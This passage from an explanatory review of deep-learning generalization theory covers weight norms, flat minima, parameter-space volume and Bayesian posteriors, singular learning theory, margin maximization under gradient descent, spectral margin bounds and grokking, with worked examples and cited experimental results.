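The other direction turns a program of n bits into a network with small weights. Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights, instead of the more obvious method of storing a few bits in each weight's value. A square matrix with about n/(log₂ n)² rows has the value δ in k of its cells and zero in the others. The zeros add nothing to the norm, and the choice of cells encodes close to log₂ n bits per nonzero weight when n is very large, so about n/log₂ n nonzero weights are enough. A small circuit scans the matrix cell by cell and writes the program into the transformer's context, and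 another circuit of fixed size runs it.

In this setting, a small norm means few nonzero weights. The theorem holds in the same form for any norm that sums the p-th powers of the weights, with p ≥ 1, because the lowest-norm networks store nearly all their information in weights of the smallest allowed nonzero size. The theorem requires fixed precision because a real-valued weight could hold unlimited information in its digits, and without a smallest nonzero size the norm would not limit the number of nonzero weights. The network must also be able to loop, since a transformer that runs for a fixed number of steps cannot carry out every program.

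The asymptotic formula can be far off at practical sizes. For a program of n = 1,000,000 bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but the matrix size used in the proof requires about 375,000 nonzero weights, over seven times as many. Another construction might need fewer weights, but the theorem guarantees the formula only in the limit.

Musat proves that the global minimum of the penalized training loss compresses the data almost as well as the best combination of a program and a list of corrections. The result requires a penalty strength that grows with the logarithm of the total code length. The theorem doesn't cover the path that training takes, so it doesn't show that gradient descent finds or approaches this minimum. It also leaves out other training effects that can favour small norms, such as the growth of a classifier's margin relative to its weight norm during unpenalized training.

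### What flatness implies about the function

Sharpness can be treated like the weight norm, by finding the flattest setting of the weights that computes a given function. Low sharpness is informative about the function because some functions have no flat setting, whereas high sharpness may only reflect rescaling.

Gradient descent itself limits sharpness. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle at that minimum. The minima where it can settle, called stable minima, therefore have a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most 2/η.

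Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show what this implies for networks with one hidden layer. If the loss is half the mean squared error and all inputs lie within distance r of the origin, then

Σ |a_k|·|w_k|·g_k ≤ ½λ_max − ½ + (r + 1)·√(2 × loss),

where λ_max is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. The left-hand side is the sum of products from the two-layer cost, except that each unit k has an additional factor g_k that depends on the training inputs. Rescaling a unit does not change its term. The bound therefore limits the function, and a larger step size gives a tighter limit.

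The factor g_k makes this limit much weaker than that of weight decay. It contains the square of the share of training inputs that activate the unit, along with terms for how far those inputs lie beyond the unit's threshold and from the origin. The same quantity is also computed for the inputs on the other side of the threshold, and g_k is the smaller of the two. The squared share is 0.25 for a unit active on half of the data and 0.0001 for one active on 1%, so, leaving aside the other terms, the second unit's weights count 2,500 times less. A network can therefore be flat despite very large weights, as long as each unit with large weights responds to few inputs.

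In a high-dimensional ball, most of the volume lies near the surface, and a hyperplane can cut off a small cap that contains only a few data points. The number of separate caps grows exponentially with the dimension. Liang and colleagues use these caps to construct functions that satisfy the limit imposed by flatness but are hard to learn. For n training inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, they prove that the worst generalization gap among flat solutions shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions that minimize the loss with weight decay, the known rate is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

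Halving a gap that shrinks as n^(−1/4) takes 16 times as much data. If the gap shrinks at the fastest rate possible for flat solutions, halving it takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and more than 10¹⁵ times as much in 100. The last two figures are for the worst flat solution, and gradient descent might find a better one.

Experiments by Liang and colleagues show that training can reach the flat but complicated solutions that the theory predicts. They trained a network of 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian stayed near 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Each unit responded to at most 10% of the data but had large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering, and the mean squared error was 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active,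 the weights stayed small and the error was 0.055. Because the step size and the weight decay changed together, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

How much flatness constrains the function depends on the data. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove that if the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the guaranteed rate depends on m instead of the dimension of the larger space. This may help explain why flat solutions often generalize well on real data, which tend to have fewer effective dimensions than the space they lie in. At the other extreme, if all inputs lie exactly on a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any single point from the rest, so a network with one unit per training example can fit any labels, even random ones. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, the top eigenvalue at this solution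 is at most 1 + 3/n, so a network at a very flat minimum may have only memorized its training data.

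## Do simple functions take up more of parameter space?

In the networks that researchers have tested, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function's representation cost depends only on the lowest-cost weight setting that computes it, whereas its probability under random weights depends on how much of parameter space all such settings fill. If simple functions fill most of parameter space, training may find them mainly for that reason.

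### The probability of a function

Because rescaling can make the volume of a function's weight settings infinite, researchers weight it by a probability distribution p(θ), usually a Gaussian like the one from which training draws its starting weights. The probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where 1[f_θ = f] is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over parameter space, but for a fixed architecture and p(θ) the result belongs to the function. Every setting that computes f contributes to the same total, so rescaling or reordering units has no effect on it.

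Take a network with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and draw both weights from a standard Gaussian. Only the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ matter, which leaves six functions:

| Function | Weights that compute it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | Both positive | 1/4 |
| x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, positive sum | 1/8 |
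| x₁ AND NOT x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, negative sum | 1/8 |
| x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, positive sum | 1/8 |
| x₂ AND NOT x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, negative sum | 1/8 |

The other ten Boolean functions of two inputs have probability zero. If the outputs are real numbers, a single exact function usually has probability zero too, so in experiments researchers define a function by its labels on a fixed set of inputs.

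### Why probable functions must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from earlier work on input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

Here K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, for example by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The largest probability that f can have therefore falls exponentially with K̃(f).

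The bound comes from a coding argument. A short program can describe the architecture and the distribution of weights, compute the probability of every function, and assign short codewords to the probable ones. In an efficient code, a function with probability P gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits. A function that random weights produce once in a thousand draws needs only about 10 bits beyond the fixed length of the program, so it cannot be complex.

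The argument works in only one direction, because a simple function can still be improbable, as "always 1" is in the two-weight network. The bound also holds if all functions are equally likely, so it does not prove that neural networks favour simple ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Random networks and trained networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings for their network with seven binary inputs and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the most common one made up about 1% of the sample.

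Extrapolating this formula to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, of which the sample could cover only about ten. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, had little effect on the curve.

Training does not draw weights at random, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training with random draws. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run at zero training error, and recorded the labels each network gave to 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of labels.

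The comparison was with the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit every training example:

P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D), for every f that fits the training data D.

P(D) is the total probability of all functions that fit the data. Drawing random weights until a network gets 10,000 labels right is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider.

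The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two methods' probabilities for such a function typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Similar correlations appeared with convolutional networks on images of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

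The agreement across 913 functions may be less remarkable than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images reproduced the probabilities of whole functions. Two methods that misclassify the same images at similar rates will therefore also give similar probabilities to whole functions.

### The volume hypothesis

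According to the volume hypothesis, weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well take up much more volume in parameter space than those that fit the data but generalize poorly. If so, almost any method of finding weights that fit the data should generalize, and gradient descent is not essential. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, and considers it likely false for real networks.

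Pakman and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until they found some that fit up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalized worse than SGD-trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger training sets, and often found that typical weights that fit the data generalized as well as SGD-trained ones or better.

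In their 2026 re-examination, Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between. Their networks had at least 75,958 weights, each either −1 or 1, so "volume" was simply a count of settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, using a random walk called the Wang-Landau algorithm:

1. Flip a few weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
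3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor above 1, which discourages the walk from returning there.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

The walk settles when the estimates correctly offset the true counts. Some runs took over 600 hours.

The table shows results for the smallest of the three architectures. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing images.

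| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient-based training beat the typical random solution in every comparison across all architectures, by 5.4 to 30.2 percentage points. The lead mostly shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

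These results weaken the claim that the architecture alone explains generalization. With little data, gradient descent finds good solutions that random sampling would almost never reach. With more data, the gap between these solutions and typical ones narrows, which fits the small difference that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 examples. The networks in these experiments had binary weights and were trained on at most 600 images, so it is still unknown whether the gap closes in ordinary networks.

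Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a deep network, the hypothesis fails when the width is large compared with the depth and holds when the depth is large compared with the width.

The volume around a single trained network is a different quantity. Doubling the width of a minimum along each of N weights multiplies its volume by 2^N. However, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small minima can together give good solutions a large total volume.

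### A generalization bound from the probability of the labels

If random weights fit the training data with probability P(D), drawing weights until they fit takes 1/P(D) draws on average. Pakman and colleagues liken this to choosing from a class of about 1/P(D) functions, however many the network can express. The classical generalization guarantee for small classes then applies if ln(1/P(D)) is small compared with the number of training examples.

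The marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound makes this precise. ("Marginal likelihood" is another name for P(D), and PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over functions chosen after seeing the data with one fixed beforehand.) For two-class problems with n training examples, Valle Pérez and colleagues give it as

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1),

where ε is the expected test error of a function drawn from the posterior. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set.

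They computed it for a convolutional network with 10,000 training images per dataset, sorted into two classes:

| Dataset | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The MNIST bound implies that random weights fit all 10,000 labels with a probability of about 10^−620, far higher than the 10^−3010 from flipping a coin for each label. For CIFAR-10, the probability is about 10^−2880, which is not much better than coin flips on a log scale, and the bound is barely below 50%.

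The bound depends on the training inputs and labels, the architecture, the distribution of random weights, and δ, but not on the trained weights. It is therefore the same for networks trained with SGD and with Adam, and for a network deliberately trained on an attack set to fail on new images. That last network does not contradict the bound, which covers typical draws from the posterior. Applying the bound to a trained network requires assuming that training behaves like such a draw.

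The bound therefore depends on both the dataset and the architecture. Zhang and Louis illustrate this by shuffling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, and its bound stayed at 14.2%. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network that relies on neighbouring pixels, the bound rose from 10.1% to 17.0%, and the test error also rose.

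Zhang and Louis find the bound more stable than weight norms when training settings change, but they acknowledge that it may be stable because it leaves out things that matter. In practice P(D) comes from the Gaussian-process approximation, which cannot represent the features that a finite network learns during training.

### The choice of distribution

P(f) depends on p(θ), but not on which weights one finds. If the standard deviation of w₁ in the two-weight network is raised from 1 to 10, the sum w₁ + w₂ nearly always has the same sign as w₁. The probability of the function x₁ then rises from 12.5% to 23.4%, and that of x₁ AND NOT x₂ falls from 12.5% to 1.6%.

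The choice of weight distribution had little effect in Valle Pérez and colleagues' ReLU network, but in the random tanh networks of *Neural Redshift*, larger weights made high-frequency functions more probable.

### The most probable weights and the most probable function

A Bayesian can also choose a single network by taking the weights with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior p(θ), this is the same as minimizing the loss with weight decay. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner et al., 2023) shows that these weights generally do not compute the most probable function.

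The two differ because a density measures probability per unit of volume, and the parameter-function map stretches some regions more than others. Where the outputs hardly respond to the weights, a large region of parameter space maps to a small region of function space, and the density of functions there is high. If different weights give different functions, the two densities are related by

log p(f_θ) = log p(θ) − ½ log det 𝒥(θ) + constant,

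where 𝒥(θ) is the average of JᵀJ over a chosen distribution of inputs, and J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

One of their examples contains a bump of fixed shape whose height is e^θ, where θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Under the prior, the most probable weight is θ = 0, which gives a height of 1. The derivative of the output with respect to θ is proportional to e^θ, so the extra term is −θ plus a constant, which moves the maximum to θ = −1.44, where the height is 0.24.

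The most probable weights also depend on the choice of coordinates. Qiu and colleagues show that using θ′ = (θ − θ₀)³ as the parameter makes the density infinite at θ₀, so θ₀ becomes the most probable setting regardless of the data. The probability of a set of labels doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them does not change the total probability of a set of weights.

The function-space version also has problems. If two hidden units have identical weights, moving them in opposite directions has no first-order effect on the function, so the determinant is zero and the density is infinite, whatever the data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of 𝒥 makes the density finite.

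Rescaling makes the determinant zero everywhere. Qiu and colleagues replace it with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. This keeps the formula finite, but its value still depends on which parameters represent the function. For f(x) = awx, the formula gives different values at a = w = 1 and at a = 0.1 and w = 10, both of which give f(x) = x. The function's true density would be the sum of contributions from the whole curve aw = 1.

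An approximate version of the correction raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 only from 96.3% to 96.4%, and reduced the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues question how much the dependence on coordinates matters in practice, since nobody changes a model's coordinates during training.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

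Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum θ* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c and k are constants. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

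If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ. For f(x) = awx fitted to (1, 1), the region is a strip around the curve aw = 1 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ instead of d/2 = 1. λ is the same at a = w = 1 and at a = 0.1, w = 10, where the loss is much sharper. Directions in which the loss is flatter than a parabola add less than ½. For example, the loss w⁴ gives λ = ¼.

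A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes near θ* by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the exponent λ. Weighting the volume by any smooth, positive p(θ) leaves λ unchanged for the same reason, so defining λ, unlike P(f), doesn't require choosing a particular p(θ). The cubic change of coordinates can change λ because its inverse is not smooth at θ₀. For the loss (θ − θ₀)², it raises λ from ½ to 3/2.

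With n training examples, the posterior probability of the region near a minimum is roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is the average loss there. If two minima have equal loss and their λ values differ by 1, the region with the lower λ is about 10,000 times as probable when n = 10,000, and this ratio grows in proportion to n.

However, λ can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. The one-weight model f(x) = w²(w − 1)x computes the zero function at both w = 0 and w = 1, but λ is ¼ at the first and ½ at the second. A measure of the function itself would have to use the smallest λ over all settings that compute it, and it would still depend on the architecture.

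Joar Skalse, a co-author of the SGD comparison, raises a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A low λ shows that the weights are redundant, but the theory gives no reason to think that redundant weights compute simple functions. Skalse's example is a model of polynomials in which the coefficient of xʲ is a product of j + 1 weights, so higher powers have more redundant weights. The example does not quite work, because each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ whether or not it is zero, and every polynomial therefore has λ = 5/2 if the data determine it fully. But the model f(x) = (1 − w²)x⁴ does support the objection. It computes x⁴ at w = 0, where λ = ¼, and the zero function at w = 1, where λ = ½, so the simpler function has the higher λ.

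Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that λ measures how much it takes, within a given model, to refine weights that are already almost right, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in isolation. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with redundant parameters can generalize at all. It does not explain why neural networks generalize on natural data, but it reduces that question to why their λ and a few related quantities are low. Skalse accepts this description of the disagreement and expects low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks.

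*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* reports early experiments on whether redundancy predicts which solution training reaches. In networks with about 20 weights, trained on four examples, the number of directions in which the weights could move without changing the training outputs was a poor predictor.

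## What does the weight norm mean if it never stops growing?

In a classifier trained without weight decay, the weight norm usually keeps growing even after the network labels every training example correctly, because larger weights make the same predictions more confident. The norm then partly reflects how long training has run. To compare networks, theorists divide the margin by a power of the norm and study how this ratio changes during training.

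### Why the loss has no minimum

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class has logit z and the other has logit 0, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). This falls toward zero as z grows but never reaches it at any finite z. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights by any c > 1 lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

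A ReLU network with three layers and no biases is homogeneous of order 3, so doubling all its weights multiplies its logits by 2³ = 8. If z was 1, it becomes 8, the probability of the correct class rises from 0.73 to 0.9997, and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.0003. Unlike rescaling a unit, doubling all the weights changes the outputs, but every predicted label stays the same.

The normalized margin also stays the same when the weights are scaled up. It is the smallest amount by which the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^L. When L = 3, doubling the weights multiplies both that amount and ‖θ‖³ by 8.

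With weight decay, the penalized loss has a minimum at finite weights, but their norm depends on the strength of the penalty. For one weight w and one example with penalized loss log(1 + e^(−w)) + ½λw², the minimum is at about w = 3.4 if λ = 0.01 and w = 7.2 if λ = 0.0001, although the two classifiers agree on the label of every input.

### How fast the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the growth for linear classifiers. If some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes, then after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

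w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded.

The logarithm comes from the exponential tail of the loss. When an example has a large margin q, its gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−q), so q grows at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−q), and therefore like log t. The exponential tail also means that an example with margin 10 has about 7 times as much influence as one with margin 12. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter, so the weights turn towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given weight norm.

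The direction of w(t) turns toward that of ŵ very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the two directions generally shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 and the distance by a factor of about two.

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that the norm of a homogeneous network of order L grows as (log t)^(1/L), where t is the number of training steps. Ignoring constants, the norm at step 1,000 doubles by step one million for a linear classifier and by step 10²⁴ for a three-layer network. The norm has no upper limit, but much of the observed growth happens before this formula becomes accurate.

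Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. The norm in the table is that of its last layer.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm doubled and the validation loss more than doubled, yet the network made fewer mistakes. Growing weights raise the loss on misclassified images because the network becomes more confident in its wrong labels. Someone who treated the norm as a measure of complexity, or watched only the validation loss, would have concluded that the network was overfitting.

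### What the direction of the weights approaches

Lyu and Li's theorem describes the direction of the weights in homogeneous networks. It has four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output depends on the weights in a sufficiently regular way. ReLU networks without biases qualify.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
- At some time, the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy.
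- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary gradient descent, the proof requires a small enough learning rate and a network whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU.

Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero, the norm tends to infinity, and the direction θ/‖θ‖ approaches that of a KKT point of the problem

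minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example n,

where qₙ(θ) is the margin of example n. A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Here, θ must be a sum of the gradients of the margins that equal exactly 1, with weights that are zero or positive. To first order, no small change can then lower the norm without pushing some margin below 1.

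Minimizing the norm with the smallest margin fixed at 1 is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. Scaling a network with normalized margin γ so that its smallest margin is 1 gives it a norm of γ^(−1/L), so a larger normalized margin means a smaller norm.

The proof uses a smoothed version of the normalized margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, where the loss is the exponential loss summed over the examples. With N examples, it is at most (log N)/‖θ‖^L below the true value, and this gap vanishes as the norm grows. Lyu and Li split the motion of the weights into a part along θ and a part perpendicular to it. Motion along θ only scales the network, and any perpendicular motion raises the smoothed margin, so the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is below the threshold.

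Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with SGD. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising. With a schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, nearly seven times as large, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The margin also rose in networks with biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

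The normalized margin depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on the function they compute. For the input x = 1 in the positive class, the ramp has a normalized margin of 0.5 if both its weights are 1, but only 0.0001 if they are 100 and 0.01. Gradient flow reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It keeps the difference between a ReLU unit's squared incoming and outgoing weights constant, so as the weights grow, the difference becomes smaller relative to their squares. Lyu and Li also define a version that divides by the product of the layers' norms, which is invariant to rescaling a whole layer but not a single unit.

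In a two-class ReLU network with one output, whose sign gives the label, a large normalized margin guarantees that every training input lies far from the decision boundary. The inequality that bounds geometric complexity also limits the slope of a ReLU network to at most (‖θ‖²/L)^(L/2), so each training input's distance from the boundary is at least L^(L/2) times the normalized margin. The inputs may still lie far from the boundary when the normalized margin is small, because lopsided weights alone can make it small.

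### The largest margin depends on the architecture

The margins in Lyu and Li's problem depend only on the function, while the norm depends on the weights. A global solution therefore represents a function with the lowest representation cost among those with a margin of at least 1 on every example. That function may not have the largest margin if margin is defined on the functions themselves, for example as the distance from the data to the decision boundary.

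A fully connected linear network and a diagonal one, in which each input has its own chain of weights, can compute the same linear functions β·x. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews results showing that minimizing the weight norm minimizes the Euclidean length of β in the fully connected network, but the sum of the absolute values of β's entries in a two-layer diagonal network.

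Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), with a positive label. The fully connected solution is β = (0.2, 0.4), and the diagonal one is β = (0, 0.5). The training point lies 2.24 from the first decision boundary and 2 from the second, so the diagonal network maximizes its margin in parameter space but not the distance in input space. The first solution labels the new input (2, −0.5) positive, and the second labels it negative. Vardi notes that the maximum margin in function space is generally not well defined for nonlinear networks.

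### A KKT point need not be an optimum

The KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proved that gradient flow can approach the direction of a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

The main example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with positive labels, and a network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Suppose that initially the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive outgoing weight, while the second is inactive on both. The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes, so the first must classify both inputs. The first unit's weights converge in direction to incoming weights (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2. At that scale, the network has a margin of 1 on each input and a squared norm of 8, so its normalized margin is 0.125.

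If each unit handled one input instead, the same margins would require a squared norm of only 3.88, for a normalized margin of 0.258. The alternative also computes a different function, in which the inputs lie 1.03 from the region where the output is no longer positive, compared with 0.25 in the trained network.

Common random initializations produce such a start with a fixed positive probability, so it is not rare. The gap also has no upper limit. For inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the trained network's squared norm is 200, while a network with one unit per input needs only about 4.

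Vardi and colleagues also found stronger guarantees in some cases. Fully connected linear networks of any depth approach a global optimum. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. A growing normalized margin is therefore evidence that training is improving the network by this measure, but it does not show how close the network is to the best possible value.

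### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Biases and residual connections break homogeneity, so the original theorem doesn't cover most networks used in practice. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends it to networks whose deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output. These include many networks with residual connections or activation functions other than ReLU. The extended result holds only after the training loss falls below a threshold, which is lower when the deviation is larger.

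Under these conditions, the norm and the loss follow the same growth formulas, a modified normalized margin keeps rising, and the weights converge in direction. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network that keeps only the part of the output that grows fastest with the weights. For example, if f(x) = a(x + relu(wx)), multiplying both weights by r multiplies the shortcut term ax by r and a·relu(wx) by r², so the simplified network is a·relu(wx).

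At a = w = 1 and x = 1, however, the two terms contribute equally. The shortcut's share falls to 9% only after both weights have grown tenfold. At a growth rate of (log t)^(1/2), tenfold growth requires raising the number of steps, t, to the hundredth power, so the shortcut may still matter in any network that people train.

### What dividing by the margin repairs

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the margin in a bound on test error. With high probability, for every γ > 0, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a term roughly proportional to

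R/(γ√n), for n training inputs of similar size.

R, the spectral complexity, is the product of two factors for a ReLU network:

R = (s₁ · … · s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here sᵢ is the largest singular value of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its units' incoming weight vectors. The first factor limits how steep the function can be, and the second is larger if a layer acts strongly in many directions. γ can be any positive number, so a few examples with tiny margins need not determine the result.

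Doubling the weights of the three-layer network multiplies both R and every margin by 8, so the bound stays the same if γ is also multiplied by 8. Without R, the bound would fail because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, scaling up the weights could make the margins as large as desired and so give a low bound for any network that fits its training data.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalization on AlexNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or batch normalization. The product of singular values kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. When they trained a network on random labels instead, its unnormalized margins looked similar to those of a network trained on true labels, but its normalized margins were much smaller. Normalized margins were also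 larger on MNIST, an easier task, than on CIFAR-10.

Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalized margins and little effect on generalization. The weight norm did not track the gap between test and training error the way the product of singular values did.

Dividing by the margin corrects for the overall scale of the weights but not for rescaling individual units. For example, R is 5.9 for a network with two hidden ReLU units, each with its own input, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises R to 29.8 without changing the function or its margins. Adding an inactive unit with large incoming weights can raise R without limit. The bound by Munn and colleagues avoids this problem by using geometric complexity instead of R.

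### Grokking as a test case

If a low weight norm means a simple function, we might expect the norm to fall before the late jump in test accuracy that defines grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) propose this explanation in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks with the norm held at various fixed values and plotted the training and test losses against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and near zero beyond some point, while the test loss was U-shaped, lowest in a middle range they call the Goldilocks zone.

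A network that starts with a large weight norm w₀ quickly reaches zero training loss near where it started, still outside that zone. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the norm as e^(−λt), so the network takes time ln(w₀/w_c)/λ to reach the zone at w_c. If w₀ is twice w_c, this delay is about 69 for λ = 0.01 and 690 for λ = 0.001. In a small network trained to imitate another, the delay was inversely proportional to λ, as predicted, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on λ.

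Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST by using only 1,000 training images and scaling up the initial weights, and they nearly eliminated it in an addition task by holding the norm at a small value. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but scaling the initial weights changes the network's outputs and how fast it learns features, as well as the norm.

Later measurements support part of this account. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. How fast the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at memorization did not. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compares two networks of the same depth trained on datasets of different sizes. The networks generalized differently, although their norms followed nearly the same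 curve.

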